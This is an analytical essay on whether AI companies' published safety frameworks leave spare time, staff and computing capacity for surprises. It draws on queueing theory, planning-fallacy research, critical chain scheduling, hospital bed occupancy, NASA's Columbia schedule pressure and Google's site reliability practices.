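# Slack, Buffers and Full-Capacity Assumptions in AI Companies' Safety Plans

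## What slack means in an AI company's safety plan

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish plans for preventing those models from causing large-scale harm. The plans require staff to finish certain tests before a release and to add safeguards if the results are bad. Anthropic's also sets safety goals with dates. Some of this work will go wrong or run late. Slack is the time, staff, computing power or money that a plan leaves uncommitted so that the company can handle problems nobody foresaw.

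Suppose a company plans to release a model in two weeks, and its testers discover a way of phrasing requests, missed by earlier tests, that gets the model to help a novice with a dangerous pathogen. The company can delay the release. It can keep the date and use more computing power to retrain a filter and rerun the tests in parallel. It can move biosecurity specialists from other work. Or it may find that the help is still well short of dangerous, in which case it can fix the problem after the release. Each option uses something the company set aside earlier or can take from someone else now. If the company has promised customers the date, other teams have booked every machine, and the only people who understand the test are already running it on the next model, the company will probably compromise on the test.

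### From test to release

A safety framework is a company's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards it will apply. Usually, the company trains a model, tests it, compares the result with a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due), adds the safeguards, and releases the model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests among the features the policies share.

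OpenAI's chain is the easiest to follow. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Before a release, staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a preset score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which can mean experts attacking the model or a study in a biology laboratory. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. The panel makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level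 for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws.

OpenAI has kept adding to this. A companion document of May 2026 applies parts of the framework to legal duties in California and the European Union, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Each new requirement may well be an improvement, but it also adds a step that can run late.

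Anthropic covers the same matter in several documents. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists capability thresholds and, for each, what the company plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it went ahead with them. It also publishes a shorter-range report, the system card, with each new model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

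Anthropic also keeps a safety roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. On 19 October 2026 the roadmap had five goals, due between 15 December 2026 and 1 July 2027, ranging from a policy proposal on outside evaluators to a broad hardening of internal security. The company says these are public goals on which it will grade itself, but "not hard commitments". It wants them to act as a forcing function, meaning something that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off.

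The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same structure but uses different terms. Its tests have an "alert threshold". When a model reaches one, the company draws up a response plan and withholds general release until an internal body approves a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Four places where slack can sit

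A buffer is slack placed at a specific point in a plan for a specific purpose, such as four weeks between the expected end of a test and the release date. Reserve capacity is staff or computing power that a company keeps available for emergencies, either idle or assigned to work that people can drop at once. Utilisation is the share of available capacity in use. A test team with 100 working hours a week and 95 hours of booked work is at 95% utilisation, which leaves five hours for unexpected work.

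A plan rests on a full-capacity assumption when it works only if every resource is fully used and every step finishes on time. Companies seldom state this assumption, but readers can sometimes infer it from a plan's dates. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. Two of the goals it names, automated investigation of attacks and close monitoring of its own AI development, have a target date of 1 January 2027. If the capability arrives at the early end of the company's forecast, when a lack of slack would do the most harm, the buffer between having these protections and needing them is between zero and a few weeks. If it arrives a year later, the buffer is about a year.

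The most familiar kind of slack is spare time in a schedule, and Anthropic has a small buffer of this kind. A Risk Report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so its writers don't have to incorporate last-minute changes. This protects the quality of the report but adds no time before a release that is two weeks away.

Spare computing power lets a company rerun tests, retrain a model or extend its monitoring if the machines are the right kind. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many training and testing jobs for Astra stayed on hold in August until staff had moved them to more isolated environments, so idle machines outside those environments would not have helped.

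Staff are even harder to reassign, since someone who can judge a biology test cannot necessarily judge a security breach. OpenAI's framework does include one reserve of staff, because its security requirements for models at the High level call for people on call around the clock to respond to security incidents. It has no similar arrangement for a bad safety test result just before a launch.

Another kind of slack is the threshold buffer, the gap between the capability level at which a test raises an alarm and the level at which the model would be dangerous. How long the buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. Capability can be measured by effective compute, which combines more hardware with better algorithms. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a buffer of factor *B* lasts log *B* / log *g* years. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, which the company has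 since dropped. A worked example in the current policy takes ninefold growth as the normal pace and 81-fold growth as double that pace. A sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the normal pace and five at the doubled one, so the same buffer gives the company less time when research speeds up.

OpenAI uses a gap of this sort between its High and Critical levels for AI that speeds up AI research. It treats High as the point by which it must have made significant progress on the safety and security investments that Critical will require. How many months the gap lasts depends on how quickly models advance from High to Critical.

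Slack is different from redundancy, which is a second safeguard in case the first one fails. OpenAI, for example, trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and also runs monitors to catch users who get past the refusals. Both safeguards work all the time, so neither provides spare capacity for a test that is running late. A company can therefore spend heavily on safety and have no slack. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it monitored. That is a large amount, but it is already committed, so if the monitoring had to double next week, OpenAI would have to find the extra machines elsewhere.

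Waste is free capacity that would not help with any surprise the company can foresee, even roughly. Slack can look the same, but somebody can say what kind of trouble it is for and get it there in time. By that standard, specialists busy with research they could drop this afternoon are slack, although they are never idle. Idle machines in the wrong environment are waste.

### Four questions for a plan

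Whether a plan has room for surprises comes down to four questions:

1. Is there a named reserve in the plan, in weeks, people, machines or money?
2. Is that reserve free of other claims?
3. Is it known who may draw on it?
4. Is there a written instruction for what happens if a step fails?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both most detailed about what happens when a step fails. OpenAI's panel can ask for more testing, stronger safeguards or a more restricted release, and at the Critical level the company commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's commitments are looser, but it has a procedure for reporting and explaining missed goals.

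Both frameworks also assign responsibility for finding resources. At OpenAI it falls to the chief executive or a delegate. At Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources". Neither company gives a figure for what is sufficient. Apart from OpenAI's on-call security staff, neither framework names a reserve of people or machines, so there is no reserve to check for competing claims.

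Other demands on resources do arise, and they can come from safety work itself. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the deadline for one phase of an experimental security project from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the resources for its broader security goal. The company judged that this would bring more safety, and it may well have been right. Still, it delayed one safety goal to advance another, as normally happens when priorities change and there are no resources in reserve.

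In the rare case that a severe risk develops quickly, OpenAI staff can ask the Safety Advisory Group to "fast-track" a report. This changes the order in which the group reads reports, so the other reports wait longer unless the group has time to spare.

### Unwritten slack and the power to pause

A plan that doesn't mention slack may still have some. Anthropic keeps parts of its roadmap from the public, so an outsider cannot rule out a reserve in the full version. Staff may have padded their estimates. Slack can also come from starting early, and OpenAI promises to begin work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. It also expects that most releases will need few new safeguards because old ones carry over, which frees people for the release that does need them. Projects can also finish ahead of schedule. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the archive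 of its roadmap, lists an automated system for attacking the company's own safeguards that staff finished twelve weeks early, although Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success.

A safety plan's failure to mention slack is weak evidence that the company has none, and better evidence that nobody has the job of protecting it. If spare machines aren't labelled as reserved, a manager who needs them for a product launch can take them without breaking any rule, and may not know that anyone was counting on them.

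A company can also make room in its schedule by postponing a safety check. Under an alignment goal that Anthropic retired in October 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, "and usually will", allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete, if staff finished the audit within a reasonable period. Until then, the company carries risk it has not examined.

The largest source of unwritten slack is the power to pause. The idea of a safety framework has included it from early on. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists as good practice "being prepared to pause development or deployment" when safeguards are not in place. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, but it commits to delaying in only two situations. Both involve models able to automate AI research, and both depend on where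 its rivals stand. In one, Anthropic has a clear lead. In the other, it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it has not yet matched them.

A pause can add four weeks to a schedule, but only if an executive decides, with the launch close and the evidence incomplete, that the problem is bad enough to justify an immediate delay. Nobody has to make that decision if the four weeks are already in the schedule. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what a good argument is. This objection applies to pausing because the people who would have to reject the argument are the ones with a release to deliver.

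A pause provides only time. When OpenAI stopped some of its research jobs after a security incident in 2026, staff had to review each one to determine whether it could safely resume, so the length of the pause depended partly on how many people could do that work.

A company can make part of the decision in advance. Under OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026, an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so nobody has to argue for the pause first. The rule applies to individual training runs and other uses of a model, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent for a release date.

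## Why plans without spare capacity run late in theory

A company can decide in advance when to stop a model, but someone still has to investigate the problem, and that person may already be busy. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can be used to estimate how long work waits when the people who do it are nearly always busy.

### How a nearly full team falls behind

Imagine a team that evaluates AI models. It can finish μ jobs a week on average, and new jobs arrive at random at an average rate of λ a week. The team does one job at a time, in order of arrival. Job lengths are random too. Most jobs are short and a few are very long, and the time staff have already spent on a job is no clue to how much remains. (Mathematicians call this an exponential distribution.)

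Let L be the average number of jobs with the team, including the one in progress, and W the average time from a job's arrival to its completion. A new job finds L jobs ahead of it on average. Each of them needs another 1/μ weeks, even the half-finished one, and then the new job needs 1/μ weeks of its own. So W = (L + 1)/μ. By a result called Little's law, the average number of jobs in a system equals the arrival rate times the average time each job spends there, or L = λW. Putting the two together gives μW = λW + 1, and therefore

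W = 1/(μ − λ).

The delay depends on spare capacity, the gap between capacity and demand. Suppose the team can finish one job a week. At 80% utilisation, a job takes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 weeks on average, including four weeks of waiting. At 95%, it takes 20 weeks. If the company raises the team's capacity by a fifth, to 1.2 jobs a week, while 0.95 jobs a week keep arriving, the average falls to 1/(1.2 − 0.95) = 4 weeks. The delay falls by four fifths because spare capacity grows to five times its previous size, from 0.05 to 0.25 jobs a week.

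Anyone setting a deadline needs to know more than the average completion time. In this model, a deadline that nine jobs in ten will meet has to allow 2.3 times the average.

| Utilisation (capacity of one job a week) | Average weeks to finish a job | Weeks within which nine jobs in ten finish |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 11.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 23 |
| 95% | 20 | 46 |

Recovery from a surprise also depends on the gap between the rate at which a team can finish jobs (μ) and the rate at which new ones arrive (λ). If an incident adds four jobs to the backlog, the team works off the extra at an average of μ − λ jobs a week. For a team that can finish one job a week, that takes 20 weeks at 80% utilisation and 80 weeks at 95%.

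Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012) describes a pharmaceutical company whose scientists waited three to four months for animal tests that took a little over a week to perform. The company judged its testing department by how efficiently it used its resources, so the department kept itself fully booked. In the one-job-a-week model, that delay corresponds to utilisation of about 93%. The article draws on its authors' consulting work, so the example is an illustration, not a measurement. One author also surveyed product-development managers on executive courses and found that the average manager kept utilisation above 98%.

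Safety tests are probably less regular than the jobs in this example, since a rerun of an automated test and a laboratory study can differ enormously in length. In the early 1960s the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that allows for this:

average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (a² + s²)/2 × average job length.

Here ρ is utilisation, *a* is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and *s* is the same ratio for job lengths. Both ratios equal 1 in the example above, so the formula gives the same 19-week wait at 95% utilisation. If nine jobs in ten took half a week and the tenth took five and a half weeks, the average job would still take one week, but *s*² would be 2.25 and the wait would grow to about 31 weeks. Even if every job took exactly one week, the wait would be nine and a half weeks, because jobs would still arrive in bunches.

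The lecture notes *Queueing systems with general interarrival times* compare this approximation with exact results at 90% utilisation and find it 4 to 8% too high in the cases they try. They also give an example in which more regular deliveries reduce delays without extra capacity. A robot receives a batch of raw material every eight hours on average and needs six hours to process it. When the time between deliveries has a standard deviation of four hours, a batch takes about 9.25 hours from delivery to completion. Reducing that deviation to one hour cuts this to about seven hours, though the robot is just as busy. An AI company might get a similar benefit from spacing its model releases more evenly.

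### Where the queue is a poor model

Most of a test team's work arrives predictably, because managers know roughly when a model will finish training and can book testers for it. *A Practice-Oriented Overview of Call Center Workforce Planning* contrasts non-urgent healthcare, which can spread its patients over time by giving them appointments, with call centres and emergency departments, which have to meet demand almost at once. Release tests are more like appointments, and incidents are more like emergencies. A well-scheduled team can run at high utilisation without long queues if nothing unexpected happens.

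Schedules can also make work arrive in bunches. When a model finishes training, many tests fall due together. If four one-week jobs reach the team on the same Monday, the last one finishes after four weeks, even if the team was idle for the whole month before.

The figures for 95% utilisation are also long-run averages. A queue that starts empty at 95% utilisation takes years to reach that average, and by then the company will have hired people or changed the work. I don't expect any real team to see exactly 20 weeks.

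The biggest difference between the formula and a real company is that staff can cut a job short, while the formula assumes every job runs to the end, however late. If the release date is fixed, testers may run half the planned tests and report on time. A plan with no slack might then never miss a date, and an outsider who checked only the dates would think it was working. Letting urgent jobs jump the queue, as OpenAI does with its fast-tracked reports, doesn't lower the average delay unless the urgent jobs are also the short ones.

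### Five dates at once

Even if every goal in a safety roadmap has its own team and is likely to be on time, the roadmap as a whole can still be likely to run late. Suppose it has five goals, each with an independent 80% chance of being on time. The chance that all five are on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. For a 95% chance of meeting all five on time, each goal would need a chance of about 99%.

Staff would still meet four of the five goals on average. The 33% chance of meeting all five matters when the company needs them all at once, for example because its argument that a model is safe relies on both security and monitoring being in place.

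Goals inside one company are unlikely to be independent, and depending on how they are linked, the chance of meeting all five can be anywhere from 0% to 80%. If all five need the same new computing cluster and nothing else can go wrong, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of meeting all five is 80%. If the goals are linked only by a 10% risk of a crisis that makes staff miss everything, and each still has an 80% chance overall, the chance of meeting all five is about 50%.

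Competition for resources has the opposite effect. Suppose the company has enough people for only four of the five goals and is equally likely to drop any one of them. Each goal still has an 80% chance of being met, but the company never meets all five. Anthropic made this kind of trade in May 2026, when it decided to delay one security project for the sake of another.

Goals can also form a chain, where staff must finish one before starting the next. If each goal has an 80% chance of being on time when the previous one was, and no chance otherwise, the fifth has only a 33% chance of being on time. A two-week buffer between goals can keep a two-week delay in one from delaying the next.

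People tend to misjudge such odds. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times running from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble put back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the single draw had a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the 90% and not adjusting far enough downwards. They expected the same error to make planners too optimistic about finishing a project on time, since a project also needs many likely things to go right.

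### Why planners choose early dates

The planning fallacy is believing that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would submit them. The average prediction was 33.9 days. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average, and four students had still not finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% met their own best estimate. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

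In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while they predicted when they would complete an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would proceed, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about problems they had had before. When the researchers made students work out what their own past record implied for the task, 60% finished by their predicted time, compared with 29% of those who predicted without this step. But the typical error was just as large, because more of the predicted times were now later than the actual finish. A schedule can therefore still need a buffer after better forecasting habits have removed its bias.

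These were students working alone. A company might do better because it has project managers and records of past work, but it might also do worse. According to the British Psychological Society, a 2005 study by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin found that people who estimated times in a group focused more on positive things, such as their skill at the task. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* cites earlier experiments in which paying people for accurate predictions reduced the bias and paying them for finishing quickly made it worse. A company racing its competitors has strong reasons to reward speed.

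### Parkinson's law and the price of idle time

This suggests that companies should add time to their plans. One objection is that staff will use it up. Parkinson (1955) wrote in *Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay about the civil service, that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". His example was a lady of leisure who takes all day to send a postcard that would take a busy man three minutes. If he was right, a four-week buffer before a release would make the tests finish four weeks later and leave the company as exposed to surprises as before.

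Some better evidence than the postcard comes from the same planning experiments. Buehler and colleagues gave students a computer assignment that took about an hour. Students with a one-week deadline finished it after 4.3 days on average, and students with a two-week deadline finished after 9.1 days. The computer recorded when they finished but not how long they worked, so the second group may have put the work off rather than spent longer on it. Either way, the result is much the same for someone hoping to have a spare week at the end.

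Deadlines set by other people also seem to work. Among students whose academic projects had an outside deadline, 80.6% met it, while only 38.7% finished by the time they had predicted. This lends some support to Anthropic's hope that public goals will act as a forcing function. However, people who finish just before the deadline have little time left when something goes wrong.

Staff may also have reasons to slow down. *Work expands to fill the time available* (2010) presents a method for estimating how many e-mails the agents in a contact centre could answer. The historical data are misleading, partly because agents have an incentive to work more slowly when the centre is overstaffed. A manager who relied on those data would conclude that the centre had no slack, and might hire more people than it needed.

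Idle capacity also costs money, and the queueing model gives a rough idea of when it is worth paying for. If the team at 95% utilisation expands its capacity by a fifth, the average number of unfinished jobs falls from 19 to 3.8. Assuming the expansion also raises the team's budget by a fifth, it pays for itself if delaying one job by one week costs the company more than about 1.3% of the team's original weekly budget. Further expansions quickly become harder to justify. A second one of the same size cuts the average delay only from 4 weeks to 2.2, and it pays for itself only if the same one-week delay costs more than about 12% of that budget.

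When AI companies are racing each other, the main downside of spare capacity is lost work and lost ground, rather than the money spent. Few people can judge the results of a model's biology tests, and any who are kept waiting for emergencies aren't building safeguards. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals will also see falling behind them as bad for safety. These are good reasons not to leave specialists idle, but much weaker reasons not to keep them on research they can drop when an emergency comes.

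### Goldratt's shared buffer

In his business novel *Critical Chain* (1997), the management writer Eliyahu Goldratt describes projects in which people hide spare time in the estimate for every task. O'Reilly's *The Critical Chain Approach* puts this padding at more than 200% of the working time in some cases. Goldratt proposes moving the padding out of the tasks and into one project buffer before the promised date. *Analysis of resource buffer management in critical chain scheduling* explains that smaller "feeding buffers" go where side tasks join the main sequence.

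Suppose a project has five tasks in sequence, and the length of each varies around its average with a standard deviation of two weeks. Padding every task by two weeks adds ten weeks to the schedule. If lengths follow a bell curve, each task then has an 84% chance of meeting its padded date. But if staff use up any time they gain, as Parkinson would expect, a single overrun makes the project late, and the chance of finishing on time is 0.84⁵, or 42%. If staff instead start each task as soon as the previous one ends, early and late finishes partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the whole project is 2 × √5, or about 4.5 weeks. A shared buffer of 4.5 weeks then gives an 84% chance of finishing on time, with less than half the padding.

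The saving depends on the delays being independent. If one cause delays all five tasks, the standard deviation of the total is ten weeks, and sharing the buffer saves nothing. The saving also depends on people handing over their work early, which they have little reason to do if managers will then expect the same speed next time. In the version taught by TOCICO, a certification body for Goldratt's methods, staff give estimates they have an even chance of meeting, managers do not hold them to those estimates, and the project buffer is a third of the project's duration. TOCICO warns that some lead times are fixed and that cutting those in half is unrealistic. An example would be a laboratory study that has to wait for cells to grow.

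Project managers disagree about how much of this is new. *Critical path, or chain, or both?* argues that ordinary scheduling methods can already express the buffer as "float", the amount of time a task can slip without delaying the project. A review of the research, *Critical chain project management*, concludes that the method is still being studied and that it is unclear when companies should use it.

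### What each side predicts

The two sides expect different things of a safety plan that runs at full stretch.

| Evidence | If the lack of slack does the harm | If people mostly waste slack |
|---|---|---|
| Dated goals | Staff miss more goals than the company's stated confidence implies, especially after surprises | Staff finish most goals close to the date, whether it is early or late |
| More time for a test | Testers complete more of the planned work and find more problems | Testers finish later and find nothing more |
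| A heavier workload | Delays and cuts to tests grow faster than the workload | Staff work faster, and the quality of the tests holds up |
| A sudden incident | Other safety work stops, and the backlog lasts for months | Managers quickly find people on less important work, and the safety goals stay on course |

A company may meet a goal exactly on its date because the work expanded to fill the time available, as Parkinson's law predicts, or because time was short and staff trimmed the work to fit. To tell which happened, one has to compare what the company delivered with what it originally promised.

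## What reserve capacity has done in other fields

A team working near full capacity falls behind, but the queueing formula alone is not enough to determine how full is too full. Hospitals, NASA and Google have each tried to set a figure, and management researchers have looked for the point at which a company has too much slack.

### Hospital beds and the 85% figure

The best-known number, 85% bed occupancy, comes from a simulation that Bagust, Place and Posnett published in the BMJ in 1999. *Does a speciality ward structure remain a sustainable approach* (Williams, Allen and colleagues, 2012) describes the model as a spreadsheet of an imaginary English hospital with 200 beds for emergency patients, based on data from two real hospitals. Patients arrived at random, and the researchers estimated how often someone who needed a bed at once would find none. The risk became noticeable when average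 occupancy passed about 85%. At 90% or more, the hospital could expect regular shortages and periodic crises that might take weeks to clear. At 85%, 30 of the 200 beds are empty on average, and Bagust and colleagues argued that whoever buys the hospital's services should pay for the empty beds too.

Others then applied the 85% figure more widely. In *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy*, Bain, Taylor and colleagues (2010) quote an Australian college of emergency doctors that thought queueing theory had shown systems, including bank counters and ticket booths, to be most efficient at 85%. Bain and colleagues write that no professional queueing theorist would agree. The best occupancy depends on how patients arrive, how long they stay, how many beds there are, and what it costs to turn a patient away compared with keeping a bed empty.

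At the same average occupancy, a small ward fills up much more often than a large one. The Strategy Unit (2024) describes a children's ward in Greater Manchester with 34 beds, which were 54% full on average. In a simple queueing model, the chance of all the beds being full was 0.1%. Cutting the ward to 22 beds would raise occupancy to the supposedly safe 85%, and the chance of a full ward to 34%. At 85% occupancy, the same kind of model gives about 45% for a 15-bed ward and about 1.5% for a pool of 200 beds. Patients who leave early make up for those who stay late in a large pool, but two long stays can fill a small ward.

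Pratt and Wood (2021), in *Addressing overestimation and insensitivity in the 85% target for average bed occupancy*, simulated hospital wards using data on patients' stays from all of England. Their targets for average occupancy range from 45% to 79% for a 15-bed ward and from 64% to 84% for a 50-bed ward, so the 85% target was too high almost everywhere. The target also depends on how often planners will accept running out of beds. For a 25-bed gynaecology ward, it is 57–58% if they accept exceeding capacity on 2% of days and 62–63% if they accept 5%.

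Hospital wards can run much fuller when their work is predictable. *A Model to Compare International Hospital Bed Numbers*, which calls the 85% rule an "urban myth", notes that day-surgery units can run at close to 100% occupancy because they draw patients from a waiting list. Guidelines from Sweden's health board set occupancy targets of 85% for unplanned care and 95% for planned care, according to *Influence of bed occupancy and patient characteristics on bedspacing practices*.

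Fuller hospitals seem to have somewhat worse results. *The association between bed occupancy rates and hospital quality* (Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani, 2022) compared English hospitals from 2010 to 2018. Occupancy five percentage points higher was associated with 1.1% higher overall mortality and 3.1% higher mortality after surgery. It was not associated with emergency readmissions, or with deaths from heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures. Bosque-Mercader and Siciliani do not claim that full beds caused the extra deaths. Most of the link came from lasting differences between hospitals, and a hospital that is always full may have other problems too.

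Nobody has enforced a reserve of beds very firmly. When an MP asked in January 1999 how much spare capacity the government advised hospitals to keep for surges, the minister gave no figure and left the matter to local health authorities and hospital trusts (Hansard, 1999). Later national guidance set a maximum occupancy of 92%, but the King's Fund's *NHS hospital bed numbers* puts average occupancy at 90.2% in 2019/20 and says it regularly passed 95% in winter. In 2022 the Royal College of Emergency Medicine was still asking hospitals to set their own thresholds and to justify going above 85% (RCEM, 2022).

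Hospitals improvise when they run out of beds. The hospital that Williams and colleagues studied had cut beds to save money, and for many weeks of the year it had to reopen some of them and use a 14-bed day-surgery ward for medical patients. Doctors had to leave their own wards to look after these patients, and the hospital paid for temporary nurses. Other hospitals have cancelled planned operations to free beds for emergencies, in effect using the capacity meant for patients awaiting surgery as their reserve.

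### NASA's disappearing margin

NASA builds reserves into its plans for large projects. Under its current rules, a project's baseline includes "unallocated future expenses", money that planners expect to need but can't yet assign to a task. The baseline also has a joint confidence level, the estimated chance that the project will meet both its budget and its schedule. NASA normally aims for 70% on large projects, so even with the reserve it should expect about three in ten to miss their budget, their schedule or both. NASA bases its commitments to Congress and the White House budget office on this baseline, so outsiders can check a project's progress against it. Including reserves means NASA has to request a larger budget and promise a later date.

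A reserve can disappear even while everyone is watching it. In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA hoped to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress by completing the station's core on time. To do so, it had to launch a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes that date as realistic when NASA first approved it. Technical problems then delayed several flights. Managers moved some of the earlier launches but kept the final date, which left ten flights to prepare and launch in less than 16 months.

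Every month the managers briefed the head of NASA, and typically more than half of their slides covered the number of spare days left before Node 2. To regain days, they scheduled work over the holidays, ran more tasks in parallel, and reduced some tests and inspections. They praised workers for each extra day they found. But by December 2002 the margin was gone. Endeavour, the shuttle that was to carry Node 2, had no spare days in its preparation for that flight or the two before it, and managers thought technical problems could cause up to 45 days of delay. They expected to launch Node 2 one to two months late but did not change the target date.

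In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam came off a shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts wanted to classify this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required staff to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers gave it a lower status. They asked for an explanation by 5 December, although the next launch was due on 10 November, and later extended the deadline until after Columbia's flight. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

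The schedule was only one reason for the managers' choice. Foam had been falling off fuel tanks for more than 20 years, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote only that the need to keep to the date may have influenced how managers dealt with the foam. It stated more firmly that the schedule had no margin for unforeseen problems. It warned that when flights follow each other so quickly, staff may not understand what went wrong on one before they launch the next. It recommended a flight schedule that matched the available resources.

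The people at the top may not have noticed the strain. Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. The board believed the workers.

### Google's cap and its error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers are programmers who keep its services running. The *Introduction* to Google's handbook on the subject caps operational work, such as answering alerts and support tickets, at 50% of their time. They spend the rest on engineering, much of it writing software that automates the routine work. Google reasons that without the cap, routine work would grow with the number of users, and the company would have to keep hiring people to keep up.

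Engineers use the protected half of their time for work such as automation, much of which they can put off during an emergency. This time therefore serves as reserve capacity, and it costs less than keeping people idle because the automation reduces later workloads. If routine work stays above the cap, Google sends the excess back to the developers who built the service. They may have to fix more of the bugs or take turns on call, which gives them a reason to build services that need less attention. Google cautions in a later workbook that the 50% target may not suit other organisations.

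An error budget is the amount of failure that a service's reliability target allows. A service with a target of 99.9% availability can be down for 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month, so a half-hour outage leaves 13.2 minutes for the rest of the month. At 99.99%, the budget is 4.32 minutes, and the same outage would be about seven times the budget.

Developers can use the error budget for changes that might break something. Once it runs out, they normally stop releasing new features until the service is back within its target. The delay falls on the people whose releases caused many of the failures. Nobody outside Google enforces this. The developers and the reliability engineers agree on the target in advance, so they have less to argue about when the service goes down. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* presents the budget as a way to settle the ongoing conflict between fast innovation and stable products.

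The same text calls 100% "the wrong reliability target for basically everything", but makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Google can accept a few minutes without e-mail in exchange for faster releases because the outage does little harm, whereas a few minutes without a working pacemaker could be fatal. Google is also describing its own method, and its accounts don't include a comparison with similar teams that worked without the rules. They are good evidence that a fast-moving software company can work within such limits, but much weaker evidence of how many failures the limits prevent.

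### How much slack helps innovation

Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?*, examined whether a department can have too much slack. They surveyed managers in 264 departments of two multinational companies and asked how badly output would suffer if the department lost 10% of its staff time or 10% of its budget. The less output would suffer, the more slack the department had. As slack increased, innovation first rose and then fell. They argued that people with no slack cannot try ideas that might fail, while people with too much keep bad projects going because nobody makes them stop.

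No one outside the organization enforces this kind of reserve. Department heads build it up or use it, and senior managers tend to look for it when they need savings. Once the reserve is gone, experiments are easy to cut because dropping them has little effect on this year's output.

Daniel and colleagues (2004) combined the results of 66 studies and found that companies with more slack generally performed better financially. Some of this association may arise because successful companies accumulate spare money. Tan and Peng (2003) found that in Chinese state-owned companies, slack that managers could easily redirect, such as spare cash, was associated with better performance, while slack already absorbed in overheads was associated with worse performance.

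None of these studies measured safety or produced a percentage that an AI company could copy. They found that more slack was not always better, which partly supports the suspicion that Parkinson and others have of idle time. Tan and Peng's result also supports keeping resources that people can move quickly, such as the time Google's engineers can free by putting a project aside.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

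Hospitals can size their wards because they have years of admissions data. An AI company can collect similar data on its routine work, such as how often staff repeat tests and how long the repeats take. But it has no data on failures of a kind it has never seen. A buffer based on past delays covers similar delays, but it may be far too small for a model that behaves in a new way.

NASA's experience suggests that even a long record can mislead. Before the flight that preceded Columbia's, NASA's safety office estimated a 1% chance that foam would come off the same part of the tank. After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had staff re-examine the old photographs. They found two losses that nobody had noticed, and the board put the rate at about one flight in ten. NASA had more than 100 flights to learn from and was still wrong by a factor of about ten. AI companies have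 fewer comparable cases, and their models change between cases.

The effect of pool size carries over more easily, because it doesn't depend on the kind of work. A company might have five specialists who can each assess one dangerous biology result at a time, with results arriving at random. If the specialists are busy 85% of the time, the hospital model gives a 65% chance that all five will be occupied when a new result arrives. To cut this to 5%, the company would have to keep them busy only 38% of the time. Few companies would pay for that unless the specialists spent the other 62% of their time on research they could drop. Training more people to do these assessments would also help by enlarging the pool.

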